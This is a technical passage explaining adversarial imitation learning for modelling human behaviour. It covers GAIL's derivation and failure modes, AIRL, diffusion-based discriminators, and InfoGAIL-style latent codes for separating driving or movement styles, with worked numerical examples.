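Ho and Ermon asked which policy results from inferring a reward with causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then running reinforcement learning on it. They allowed any reward function at all. With that much freedom a reward function can overfit a small set of demonstrations, so they subtracted a penalty ψ(r), called a regulariser. They proved that the two steps together produce the policy that minimises

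−H(π) + max over r of [ Σ (ρ\*(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) r(s, a) − ψ(r) ],

where ρ\* is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The bracket is the biggest lead that any reward function can give the demonstrator over the policy, after subtracting the penalty. Inferring a reward and then maximising it is therefore a roundabout way of bringing ρ_π close to ρ\*, and the choice of ψ decides what "close" means.

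Without a penalty, a huge reward on a single mismatched pair would make the lead arbitrarily large, so the policy has to match ρ\* exactly. This is a bad idea with real recordings, because in a large environment almost every pair is missing from the demonstrations, and a policy that matched them exactly could never do anything they don't contain.

Abbeel and Ng's method corresponds to a different ψ, which is zero for weighted sums of the chosen features (with a weight vector of length at most 1) and infinite for every other reward. The lead is then the distance between the two sets of feature expectations.

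GAIL's regulariser allows every reward function that is positive everywhere, and sets

ψ(r) = Σ ρ\*(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s, a))) ].

This looks arbitrary until we write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D(s, a) between 0 and 1. Then e^(−r) = 1 − D, the terms in ρ\*r cancel, and the bracket becomes

Σ ρ\*(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)).

This is the usual log-likelihood score for a classifier that sees pairs from both sources, where D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the policy.) Finding the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the policy is now an ordinary classification problem, which a neural network can handle. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies GAIL to human drivers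 on the grounds that the method scales to large problems without restricting the reward to a few features.

### What the discriminator computes

Suppose that one pair makes up 0.3 of the demonstrator's steps and 0.1 of the policy's. Its contribution to the classifier's score is 0.3 log D + 0.1 log(1 − D). The derivative, 0.3/D − 0.1/(1 − D), is zero at

D = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

The reward for this pair is −log(1 − 0.75) ≈ 1.39. If the frequencies are reversed, the best D is 0.25 and the reward is about 0.29. A pair that both visit equally often gets D = 0.5 and a reward of about 0.69. So the policy can increase its reward by doing more of what it does too rarely and less of what it does too often.

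With the best D for every pair, the classifier's score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. Let m be the average of the two, scaled so that each adds up to 1. The divergence is

JS(ρ_π, ρ\*) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ\* ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 when they don't overlap. (Many authors use half this quantity.) For example, if there are only three pairs, with frequencies 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the demonstrator and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the policy, the divergence is about 0.10.

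### The training loop

Nobody knows the true frequencies in a large environment, so GAIL estimates D with a network that it trains alongside the policy:

1. Start with a policy network and a discriminator network.
2. Let the policy act in the environment and record the rollouts.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that D goes up on the demonstrations and down on the rollouts.
4. Give every pair in the rollouts the reward −log(1 − D), and use these rewards for one step of reinforcement learning.
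5. Go back to step 2.

GAIL addresses compounding error through reinforcement learning, which counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. A cloned driving policy that drifts onto the grass has no example to follow, but GAIL's policy has been on the grass during its own rollouts and learned that steering back to the road leads to higher rewards. In Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL mostly did better than cloning, especially with few demonstrations, though cloning did better on a task that involved reaching for a target.

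The policy should change only a little in step 4. In the example with three pairs, the first pair has the highest reward, so a policy that could change without limit would produce only that pair. That pair's frequency would rise to 1, against the demonstrator's 0.3, and the best D for it would fall to 0.23 and its reward to 0.26. The other two pairs would then have higher rewards, and the policy would switch to them. Ho and Ermon avoided such swings with trust region policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

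### Practising on other people

Step 2 makes GAIL slow to train. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reported that as few as 200 recorded steps of demonstration were enough for most of the standard simulated robots, but that the policy could need up to 25 million steps of its own. At ten steps per second, that is 29 days of nonstop driving. Their method, DAC, reuses old rollouts and needs about a tenth as many steps on average. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list seven adversarial methods, published between 2016 and 2024, that learn from recorded actions. Six of them have to interact with the environment during training.

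For a simulated robot on its own, these steps take only computing time. But when the aim is to model a person, the environment often contains other people, and it isn't safe to run a half-trained driving policy in real traffic or let a half-trained model of a doctor choose treatments for real patients. The modeller needs a simulator in which the other people react as real ones would, and building one means modelling people, which was the original problem.

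Errors in the simulator end up in the policy. Suppose that real drivers make room for a car that signals, but the simulated ones never do. The policy can then match the demonstrator's time in the next lane only by pushing in, and reinforcement learning may train it to do so even though the demonstrator never does.

One response is to learn policies for all the people together, as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) does. Each policy is then part of the others' environment, so a mistake in one changes the situations they all face. Another response is to learn the simulator from data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator against a critic that detects differences from reality, but it still requires live interaction because it collects new real-world data in every round.

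The need for repeated runs in the environment is much easier to meet when the environment is software. To model someone editing a document, the modeller can run the real word processor as often as necessary. This no longer works when the task includes waiting for a colleague's reply.

### The same pairs in different trajectories

GAIL's discriminator takes one state-action pair at a time as input. Ho and Ermon rely on an older result that each occupancy measure ρ corresponds to exactly one policy, π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. If the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state, a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly also matches the distribution of whole trajectories.

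People often don't satisfy this condition. For example, a driver might overtake two cars on every trip, passing both on the left on half of the trips and both on the right on the other half. The picture of the road at the second car doesn't show which side the driver used at the first. A policy that picks a side at random for each car will match the frequency of every pair, and the best possible discriminator will output 0.5 everywhere. Yet half of the policy's trips will mix the two sides, which the driver never does.

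A discriminator that judged whole trajectories would notice the mixed trips, but such discriminators are hard to train. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on a simulated four-legged robot. The resulting policy scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the demonstrator. They found that the discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. This is plausible because 50 demonstrations contain thousands of state-action pairs but only 50 trajectories.

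The alternative is to give the policy the missing information. If the situation includes the side used last time, single pairs are enough to detect the mixed trips. When the modeller doesn't know what is missing, a latent code can stand in for it, as in InfoGAIL.

### Cycling, forgetting and lost habits

Adversarial training combines a discriminator with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each is hard to stabilise on its own, and *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) calls the combination very brittle. The swings in the three-pair example are one form of this instability, and the discriminator can prolong them. For example, a policy that passes on the left too often gets low rewards for it and switches to the right. If the discriminator then trains only on recent rollouts, it gradually loses the ability to detect too many left passes, and the policy can go back to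 them.

This problem also occurs outside robotics. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains language models against a discriminator that compares their answers with ones written by people. To reduce cycling and forgetting, it trains the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older answers. It also shows the discriminator only model answers that have passed a correctness check. Otherwise the discriminator could tell model answers from human ones by their obvious errors and would learn little about how people write.

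A policy can also settle on one behaviour and lose the others, which researchers call mode collapse. Suppose a driver passes on each side half the time but the policy always passes on the left. The best D for a right pass is 1, so in theory a right pass would earn an unlimited reward. But the policy collects rewards only for actions it tries, so if it has stopped passing on the right, it never receives that reward.

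The training statistics don't reliably reveal such failures. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a simulated table game in which players hit a ball with a peg. Training was stable, and the discriminator classified only 55% to 60% of pairs correctly, as it should when a policy is close to the demonstrator. But the policy played badly. The discriminator had learned a sensible score, which fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, but the reinforcement learning failed to use it. Accuracy near chance can mean that the policy is good or that the discriminator is missing most of the differences, so the rollouts need a separate test.

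### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an extra step can raise the total but never lower it. The rewards stop when the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues use a small example to show how this can lead a policy to prolong the episode.

There are two places and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the first place to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the policy goes to the second place, back to the first, to the second again and only then to the goal. Half of each one's steps go from the first place to the second, so D = 0.5 there and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the policy's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back earns nothing because the demonstrator never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns

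0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78,

and the route with the loop earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The policy earns more by going round in a circle than by doing exactly what the demonstrator did.

Other forms of the reward have their own biases. The reward log D is always negative, so the policy gains by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by crashing. The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the policy may again learn to finish early.

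These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant D = 0.5 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. The robot then got the same positive reward for every step it stayed up. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behaviour cloning.

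DAC's remedy is to continue every trajectory after its end in an artificial "absorbing" situation that repeats for ever, and to let the discriminator judge that situation like any other. The last real step then earns

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_abs), summed over all t after T,

where s_abs is the absorbing situation. A demonstrator who finishes quickly spends more discounted time there than a policy that dawdles, so D is above 0.5 and finishing early pays. Working through the example again with discounted frequencies, the direct route earns about 70.0 and the loop about 69.0, so the demonstrator's behaviour now wins.

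Kostrikov and colleagues also tested this with people, who wore virtual-reality headsets and moved a simulated robot arm to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), the method failed completely without absorbing situations, but DAC learned quickly. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, is that the modeller has to alter the environment so that episodes never end.

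The sign of the reward deserves more attention in user modelling than it usually gets. Modellers often want to know how long someone keeps searching before giving up, and a reward with the wrong sign can make simulated users stay too long or leave too early, regardless of what real users did.

### Recovering a reusable reward

Because GAIL's discriminator changes throughout training, it never provides a stable description of what the demonstrator wants. If training succeeds, its output D ends at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so every pair gets the same reward. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn a reward that still works when the environment changes.

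AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

The policy's probability π(a | s) is known, so only f has to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Maximising the total of this reward is equivalent to solving the causal-entropy problem with f as the reward function. When the policy matches the demonstrator's policy π\*, D is again 0.5, but now this implies that exp f = π\*(a | s). So f = log π\*(a | s), and the discriminator retains information about the demonstrator's policy.

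Unfortunately, log π\* only restates the demonstrator's habits as a reward. For the commuter who usually takes the right-hand road, where the café is, it rewards turning right. If the café moves, it will still reward turning right. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h can move reward earlier or later along a path, which was the main source of ambiguity in the inferred reward. This is meant to leave g(s), which depends only on the situation, to represent the goal itself. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if an action in a given situation always has the same result, the true reward depends only on the situation, and the environment is sufficiently connected. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise ties the result to rewards that depend only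 on the situation.

Two situations are linked if some situation can lead to either of them in one step, and situations are "sufficiently connected" if chains of these links join them all. The commuter's walk fails this test because the only road to the café leads nowhere else. It would pass if the commuter could also stop and wait at any point. The records would then supply the missing evidence by showing whether the commuter lingers at the café or on the pretty road leading to it.

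AIRL recovered the true reward in small random environments with 16 situations. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the version whose reward depended only on the situation reliably found the new way to the goal. In another test, two of the ant's legs were shrunk and disabled after training. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward then scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's old policy scored −59 and failed to move forward.

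Restricting the reward to situations assumes that the person has no preferences about actions themselves. A driver who dislikes braking hard has such a preference, and g(s) can't express it unless the situation includes the driver's last action. The restriction can also lower performance. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, about the same as the demonstrator, but 892 with a situation-only one. Even with the restriction, AIRL can't separate a person's goals from their biases, because it assumes their choices are noisy but otherwise sensible.

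### Replacing the discriminator

The simplest replacement is a fixed reward of 1 for any pair that appears in the demonstrations and 0 for any other. Ciosek proved that ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward brings the policy's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's, given enough data. With 100 situations, guaranteeing that no group of pairs differs in total frequency by more than 0.1 between the policy and the demonstrator requires at least 8 million recorded steps, although the method worked with much less data in practice. The proof also requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. This requirement can't be relaxed, because any fixed reward has a best policy that never varies, so the method can't copy a driver who sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right.

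*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) returns to Abbeel and Ng's idea. Its reward weights are the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the policy's, as in the projection method. The method recalculates these weights after each small policy update, rather than solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each set of weights. It also learns the features, and those trained to predict the next situation worked best. On ten simulated tasks with one demonstration each, the method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors, without seeing the demonstrator's actions. It did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse.

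The method still needs access to the environment, and it matches only the average values of its features. Its main version also learns a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. This suits its demonstrators, which were trained programs, better than it suits people.

Other researchers kept the adversarial game but built the discriminator from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The network makes smaller errors on data that resembles its training data, so the error indicates how typical a pair is. *DiffAIL* (2023) was an early example of this approach. *SD2AIL* (2025) computes D by averaging exp(−error) over different amounts of noise, so an error of 0.1 gives about 0.90 and an error of 2 gives about 0.14.

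It might seem possible to train the diffusion model once on the demonstrations and then leave it alone, which would end the instability. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) explains why this fails: the policy can find situations that are nothing like the demonstrator's but happen to produce small errors. The model therefore has to keep training on the policy's behaviour too. In DRAIL, another diffusion-based method, the network removes noise twice, once with a label for the demonstrator and once with a label for the policy, and

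D = σ(error with the policy's label − error with the demonstrator's label),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the errors are 0.9 and 0.2, D is about 0.67. According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which adapts DRAIL to robot movement, this gives a more robust reward than the older kind of discriminator and overfits less.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, use a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion, to provide a reward through a discriminator similar to DRAIL's. The model also generates an action the demonstrator might have taken in each situation the policy reaches, and the policy learns to copy that action. This resembles DAgger with a learned model in place of the person. On six simulated tasks, the method had the best final score on five and roughly tied with cloning on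 the sixth, where the demonstrations already covered the whole route.

The improvement over GAIL was clearest when the starting positions and goals varied more than in the demonstrations. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, slightly more variation cut GAIL's success rate from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5. The new method stayed above 0.95 even with 50% more variation.

Wan and colleagues also varied the skill of the demonstrator on a simulated walking robot. When the demonstrator scored 5,357, their method reached 4,287 and a cloned diffusion policy only 2,091. With a demonstrator who scored 1,966, their method reached 2,093, slightly above the demonstrator. With a near-beginner who scored 265, the cloned policy did better, scoring 247 to their method's 99, because the discriminator could not extract a useful reward from such poor walking. On this evidence, cloning is the better starting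 point for modelling how a beginner walks.

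## How does InfoGAIL separate different ways of acting?

When drivers pass a slow car on different sides, a policy fitted to all of them can fail in two ways. Suppose half steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A policy that outputs a single steering value can take the average, 0, and hit the car. Or it can choose one side and fail to model the drivers who pass on the other.

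The training objective determines which of these happens. Steering straight has a squared error of 1 on every trip. Always going left has an error of 0 on half of the trips and 4 on the rest, which averages 2, so behaviour cloning learns to steer straight. GAIL instead compares how often each action occurs. No driver steers straight at this point, so steering straight has a Jensen-Shannon divergence from the demonstrations of 1.39, the largest possible value, while always going left has a divergence of only 0.43. GAIL is therefore more likely to drop a group.

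A policy that went left on half of the trips and right on the other half would have a divergence of zero. But the driving policies that Li and colleagues trained in 2017 can't represent this split, because they output one steering value plus noise of a fixed size. Their method, InfoGAIL (information-maximising GAIL), adds a latent code that selects one of several ways of acting.

### A code for each rollout

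InfoGAIL assumes that the demonstrations come from a mixture of policies, and that an unobserved variable c, called the code, selected one of them for each recording. The learned policy, π(a | s, c), takes the code as an extra input. For overtaking, the code is either [1, 0] or [0, 1], each with probability one half. InfoGAIL draws a code at the start of every rollout and keeps it until the end, so the policy can keep to one side.

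An extra input alone changes little, because the policy can ignore it. The discriminator doesn't see the code, so it gives the same rewards whether or not the code makes any difference. InfoGAIL therefore also rewards the policy for acting in a way that reveals the code. It measures this by the mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ,

I(c; τ) = H(c) − H(c | τ).

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the rollout, and H(c | τ) is the uncertainty after seeing it. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The mutual information, H(c) − H(c | τ), is then 0 if the code has no effect on the policy and 0.69 if every rollout is enough to identify the code.

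The remaining uncertainty depends on P(c | τ), the true probability of each code given the trajectory, which is hard to calculate. InfoGAIL trains a further network, Q, to estimate it, and uses a lower bound in place of the mutual information:

L(π, Q) = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence of Q from P, which is never negative and is zero when Q equals P. Training Q narrows the gap, and training the policy raises the mutual information.

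If Q gives both codes a probability of 0.5, the bound is log 0.5 + log 2 = 0. If it always gives the right code a probability of 0.9, the bound is log 0.9 + log 2 ≈ 0.59 nats. If it always gives one code a probability of 0.9 but that code is right only nine times in ten, the bound is only 0.37 nats, because each mistake contributes log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 to the average log probability.

InfoGAIL adds this bound to GAIL's objective, so that the policy and Q minimise, and the discriminator maximises,

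E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_π\*[log D(s, a)] − λ₁L(π, Q) − λ₂H(π),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the modeller chooses. (Li and colleagues define D the other way round.) In practice, Q looks at one pair of situation and action at a time, because whole sequences of images would be too expensive to process. At each step the policy then earns −log(1 − D(s, a)) + λ₁ log Q(c | s, a), apart from the entropy term.

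This shortcut could distort the model. While a driver is still approaching the slow car, left and right trips may look identical. The policy can get a higher reward from Q at this stage only by acting differently under each code, for example by drifting early towards one side. The discriminator penalises this if real drivers don't do it, but a large λ₁ could outweigh the penalty and exaggerate the difference between the groups.

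### The order of updates

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from their assumed distribution.
2. Let the policy produce a rollout with each code.
3. Adjust the discriminator to distinguish the rollouts from the demonstrations.
4. Adjust Q to predict the code behind each pair in the rollouts.
5. Improve the policy with a step of trust region policy optimisation, using the new discriminator and the new Q.

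Step 4 needs no human labels, because the training program drew the codes itself. Q never trains on demonstrations, but after training the modeller can apply it to real recordings. The code Q outputs for a recording indicates which of the policy's driving styles the recording most resembles.

The objective has no term for left or right. The discriminator rewards the policy for covering both sides, and Q rewards it for making the codes easy to tell apart. The policy can earn both rewards by assigning one side to each code, but it may separate the codes by some other difference between the recordings if that difference is easier to exploit.

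### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point that moves across a plane at constant speed. The unlabelled demonstrations traced three different circle-like patterns. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the circles, and GAIL produced circles but did not separate the patterns. InfoGAIL reproduced a different pattern with each of its three codes. All three methods used the same network and received a code as input, but only InfoGAIL trained the policy to use the code, so the comparison with GAIL isolates the effect of the mutual-information term.

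The driving tests in TORCS were harder, because the policy had to work from images. The two tasks were overtaking ("pass") and taking a bend on the inside or outside lane ("turn"). Each task had 80 recordings and two equally likely codes. Li and colleagues started from a cloned policy and gave it a constant extra reward for every step it kept driving. They also replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, a technique from Wasserstein GANs that is meant to reduce mode collapse.

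Early in training, the car often crashed and the codes made no visible difference. By the end, each code produced its own kind of trajectory in both tasks, with a few exceptions. With plain GAIL, the car passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, apparently because this reproduced some of the state-action pairs from the left-hand trips. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which evaluates only single pairs.

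When applied to the human recordings, Q identified the correct side for 81.9% of state-action pairs in "pass". K-means clustering reached 55.4%, barely better than chance, and a supervised network trained on labelled examples reached 90.8%. Since even the supervised network got about 9% of pairs wrong, some frames probably don't show which side the driver will take, and InfoGAIL came fairly close to what is possible. In "turn", Q classified almost every pair correctly.

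In the separate test of driving distance, the version labelled InfoGAIL averaged 1226.68, against 914.45 for GAIL and 1203.51 for the human. None of the policies in this test used a latent code, so the improvement came from other changes to the training and is not evidence that codes help. Without the added reward for speed, the distance fell to 1123.89, below the human's. Without the replay buffer, which lets the discriminator keep learning from older rollouts, it fell to 1031.13.

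### Are the codes interpretable?

The paper's full title describes InfoGAIL as "interpretable imitation learning". It is interpretable in the sense that a modeller can set the code to [0, 1] and watch what the car does. Hüyük and colleagues call this "an orthogonal notion" of interpretability, because it explains variation by grouping similar demonstrations. They want to know which considerations lead a person to a particular action, and the code doesn't show that.

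InfoGAIL also doesn't label the codes. Someone has to watch the rollouts to work out that [1, 0] goes with one side of the car, and a second training run might assign the codes the other way round. Labelling is easy when the codes correspond to two sides of a car, but if one code produces faster driving, later braking and more lane changes, one observer might call it "aggressive" and another "experienced".

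The policy for each code is still a neural network, so we can't tell from a trip being in the left-hand group why the driver chose that side or what would make them abort the manoeuvre. Each code also applies to a single rollout rather than to a person, so a driver who passes on the left on seven trips out of ten would have recordings in both groups. A model of that driver therefore also needs to record how often they use each code.

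Even the grouping can reflect something other than the driver. Suppose a driver passes on the right once because a lorry is blocking the left lane. Q may give this trip the same code as trips by drivers who prefer the right, especially if the lorry is no longer visible in the image.

Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, describe a more dangerous version of this problem in related methods that infer a code from each complete recording and train the policy to reproduce that recording. At a traffic light, the code can come to mean "stops" or "goes", and the policy then reproduces every recording without using the light's colour. In a new simulation, however, the code is drawn at random. If the light is red half the time, the code will contradict it half the time, and the car may enter the junction on red. They address this by also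 training the policy with randomly drawn codes against a discriminator. InfoGAIL always draws its codes at random, which protects its policy from this failure, but Q can still classify differences in circumstances as differences in preference.

### How many groups, and how large?

The modeller must set the number of codes and their probabilities before training InfoGAIL, and a wrong guess about the probabilities can change what the codes mean. Suppose drivers pass on the left in nine trips out of ten, but the two codes are equally likely. Among policies that match these frequencies, the one whose codes best distinguish the sides passes on the left every time with one code and 80% of the time with the other. The code and the side then share only about 0.07 nats of information. If half of the drivers pull out early and half late, a code that tracks timing can reach the maximum of 0.69 nats.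 The objective therefore favours an evenly split difference such as timing, although the side may matter more to the modeller.

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) deals with unequal groups by learning the probabilities of the codes during training and adding a small number of labelled demonstrations. The paper measures how well the codes match the true groups using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for six targets, with the most common target reached for up to 100 times as often as the rarest. InfoGAIL scored 0.301, while Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.662 with labels for 0.5% of the data.

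The labels seem to have helped more than the learned probabilities. InfoGAIL with learned probabilities but no labels scored 0.311, while the full method without learned probabilities still scored 0.607. Imbalance can't be InfoGAIL's only difficulty on this task, because reducing the ratio between the largest and smallest groups from 200 to 20 only raised its score from 0.291 to 0.328. Fu, Tang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that separating such factors without labels is inherently difficult unless the modeller builds in assumptions about the data and the model.

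*Weakly Supervised Discovery of Motion Styles for Compositional Robot Control* (2026) also reports that a few coarse labels gave better styles of robot movement than methods without labels. One of those methods had 256 codes available but used only 17, and put 51.5% of the short stretches of movement into a single code. Giving a model plenty of codes therefore doesn't ensure that it will find many styles.

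Choosing the wrong number of codes can make the separation worse. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested Ess-InfoGAIL on a robot arm that pushes an object to one of six places. The normalised mutual information was 0.90 with six codes, 0.74 with three and 0.62 with twelve. The learned policies also did much worse at the task with three or twelve codes. With too few codes, recordings of different behaviours end up in the same group, and with too many, the method has to split behaviours that belong together.

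On the same data, k-means with six groups scored a perfect 1.00. It had done poorly on overtaking, where it had to classify single frames, but here it grouped whole trajectories that were already easy to tell apart. On the six-target reaching task, where the trajectories overlap more, k-means scored only 0.43 and Ess-InfoGAIL 0.68. A simple clustering of the recordings is worth trying before training an adversarial model.

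Mone and colleagues built their own method, CoMI-IRL, around this order of work. It has three stages:

1. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It processes every trajectory twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and learns to give similar results for the same trajectory and different results for different ones.
2. An algorithm links trajectories with similar numbers into a graph and looks for tightly connected groups, without a preset number of groups.
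3. GAIL or its relative AIRL learns a separate reward and policy for each group.

A modeller can inspect the groups before training any policy, which makes it easier to tell whether a failure comes from the grouping or the imitation. CoMI-IRL scored 1.00 on three of five simulated robots, 0.84 on the reaching task and 0.78 on a walking robot.

The 0.84 is lower partly because the method found twelve groups where the designers had intended six. For each target, it separated reaches with the elbow bent one way from reaches with it bent the other way. Ess-InfoGAIL's policies mostly used one elbow position per target, so they lost part of the behaviour even though the codes matched the targets fairly well. The right number of groups depends on whether elbow position matters to whoever uses the model. Trained programs supplied all the demonstrations, so the groups were probably tidier than they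 would have been with human demonstrations.

### Inferring a style from the first few seconds

A driving simulator often needs to take over from a recorded driver and continue in the same style. InfoGAIL can't do this reliably because it draws its code at random, so a cautious driver may become reckless partway through a drive. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* cites this inconsistency as a reason InfoGAIL is of limited use for real driving.

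In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2018), Kuefler and Kochenderfer infer the code from the burn-in demonstration, the recording that precedes the takeover. Q predicts a code for every state-action pair in that recording, and the most frequent prediction becomes the code for the rest of the drive.

With this change, Q assigns the codes that it later has to predict, so it can be right every time by giving all drivers the same code. This happened when Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained the basic version, and the codes had no relation to the drivers' styles. Burn-InfoGAIL therefore includes a reward for using all codes equally often on average, which again assumes that the styles are equally common.

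The test used four kinds of computer-controlled car on an oval track: aggressive, passive, fast but keeping a long distance, and slow but tailgating. The training set had 960 five-second recordings. On new recordings, the agreement between codes and styles was 0.38 for Burn-InfoGAIL, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. InfoGAIL scored 0.16, and a support vector machine trained with labels scored 0.95. The five-second recordings therefore contained nearly all the information needed to identify the style, but Burn-InfoGAIL found well under half of it without labels.

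Burn-InfoGAIL's codes still improved the simulated driving. Over 30 seconds, the model stayed closest to the real trajectories in position and speed, while GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving. But Burn-InfoGAIL left the road in 7.4% of time steps, compared with 3.3% for InfoGAIL. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer set the codes by hand, one produced fast driving with many lane changes and another produced slow driving with few. The other two produced styles in between that had no obvious names.

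A short burn-in would be less reliable in real traffic. On the oval track, the aggressive cars ended up queuing behind the passive ones, and over five seconds an aggressive driver stuck in a queue may look much like a passive one.

*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) describes a simulator for testing self-driving cars that still uses this idea. The simulator encodes each surrounding vehicle's recent motion and assigns it to one of three style clusters. Each cluster has three specialised networks, one of which then plans the vehicle's path. These networks first learn by copying recorded movements, with penalties for leaving the road or getting too close to other vehicles.

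### Codes that change during a task

Burn-InfoGAIL, like InfoGAIL, assumes that a person acts the same way from start to finish. This is reasonable for a cautious driver over 30 seconds, but not for someone who parks, unloads the car and drives off. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) rejects methods with a fixed latent state for this reason. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) adds that styles can operate on different timescales and vary within a single trajectory.

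Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, let the code change at every step to mark sub-tasks, such as driving straight, changing lanes and braking. They could not simply reuse InfoGAIL's bound. With a sequence of codes, it would require Q to infer the current code from the whole trajectory, including steps that haven't happened yet, and a policy that is still acting can't wait for them. They therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, which depends only on the past. The term for each step becomes

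log q(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, τ₁, …, τₜ),

where τ₁, …, τₜ is the trajectory up to the present. Before the adversarial training, a separate network learns from the demonstrations to choose each code from the current situation and the previous code.

In Sharma and colleagues' clearest test, the demonstrator draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise. The demonstrator therefore moves in opposite directions at each position on the circle, so position alone can't determine the action. With two codes, the method assigned one to each direction. By swapping the order of the codes, the researchers could make the policy draw the anticlockwise circle first, which no demonstration did.

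But this division depended on an extra penalty for switching codes. Without it, the method split the demonstrations into semicircles, which Sharma and colleagues accept as a valid solution. The demonstrations don't rule out that division, though a person would find "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" more natural. The penalty builds in the assumption that people rarely change sub-tasks, which suits circle drawing but might hide the quick switches of someone who checks their messages every few seconds.

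Finding the right sub-tasks doesn't guarantee a competent policy either. The method correctly separated picking from placing after training on 500 demonstrations of a robot picking up an object and moving it to a target, but its policy failed to grasp the object, as did GAIL's. The method's policy succeeded much more often after the team also trained it to copy the demonstrated actions directly.

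*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) treats the changing code as the person's intent. Someone loading boxes into a truck might intend to fetch a particular box and then, after picking it up, to reach the truck. IDIL learns a policy π(a | s, x), where x is the current intent, and a model ζ(x′ | s, x) of how intents change. It alternates between inferring the most likely sequence of intents in each demonstration and using these sequences to improve both models. The imitation step uses IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator, to avoid the instability of adversarial training.

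The modeller still has to list the possible intents in advance. IDIL can run without labels, but Seo and Unhelkar labelled the intents in 20% of the training trajectories so that the learned intents would match the real ones. IDIL then identified the current intent 93% of the time, against 33% for guessing, in a task with three landmarks to visit and a hand-written program as the demonstrator.

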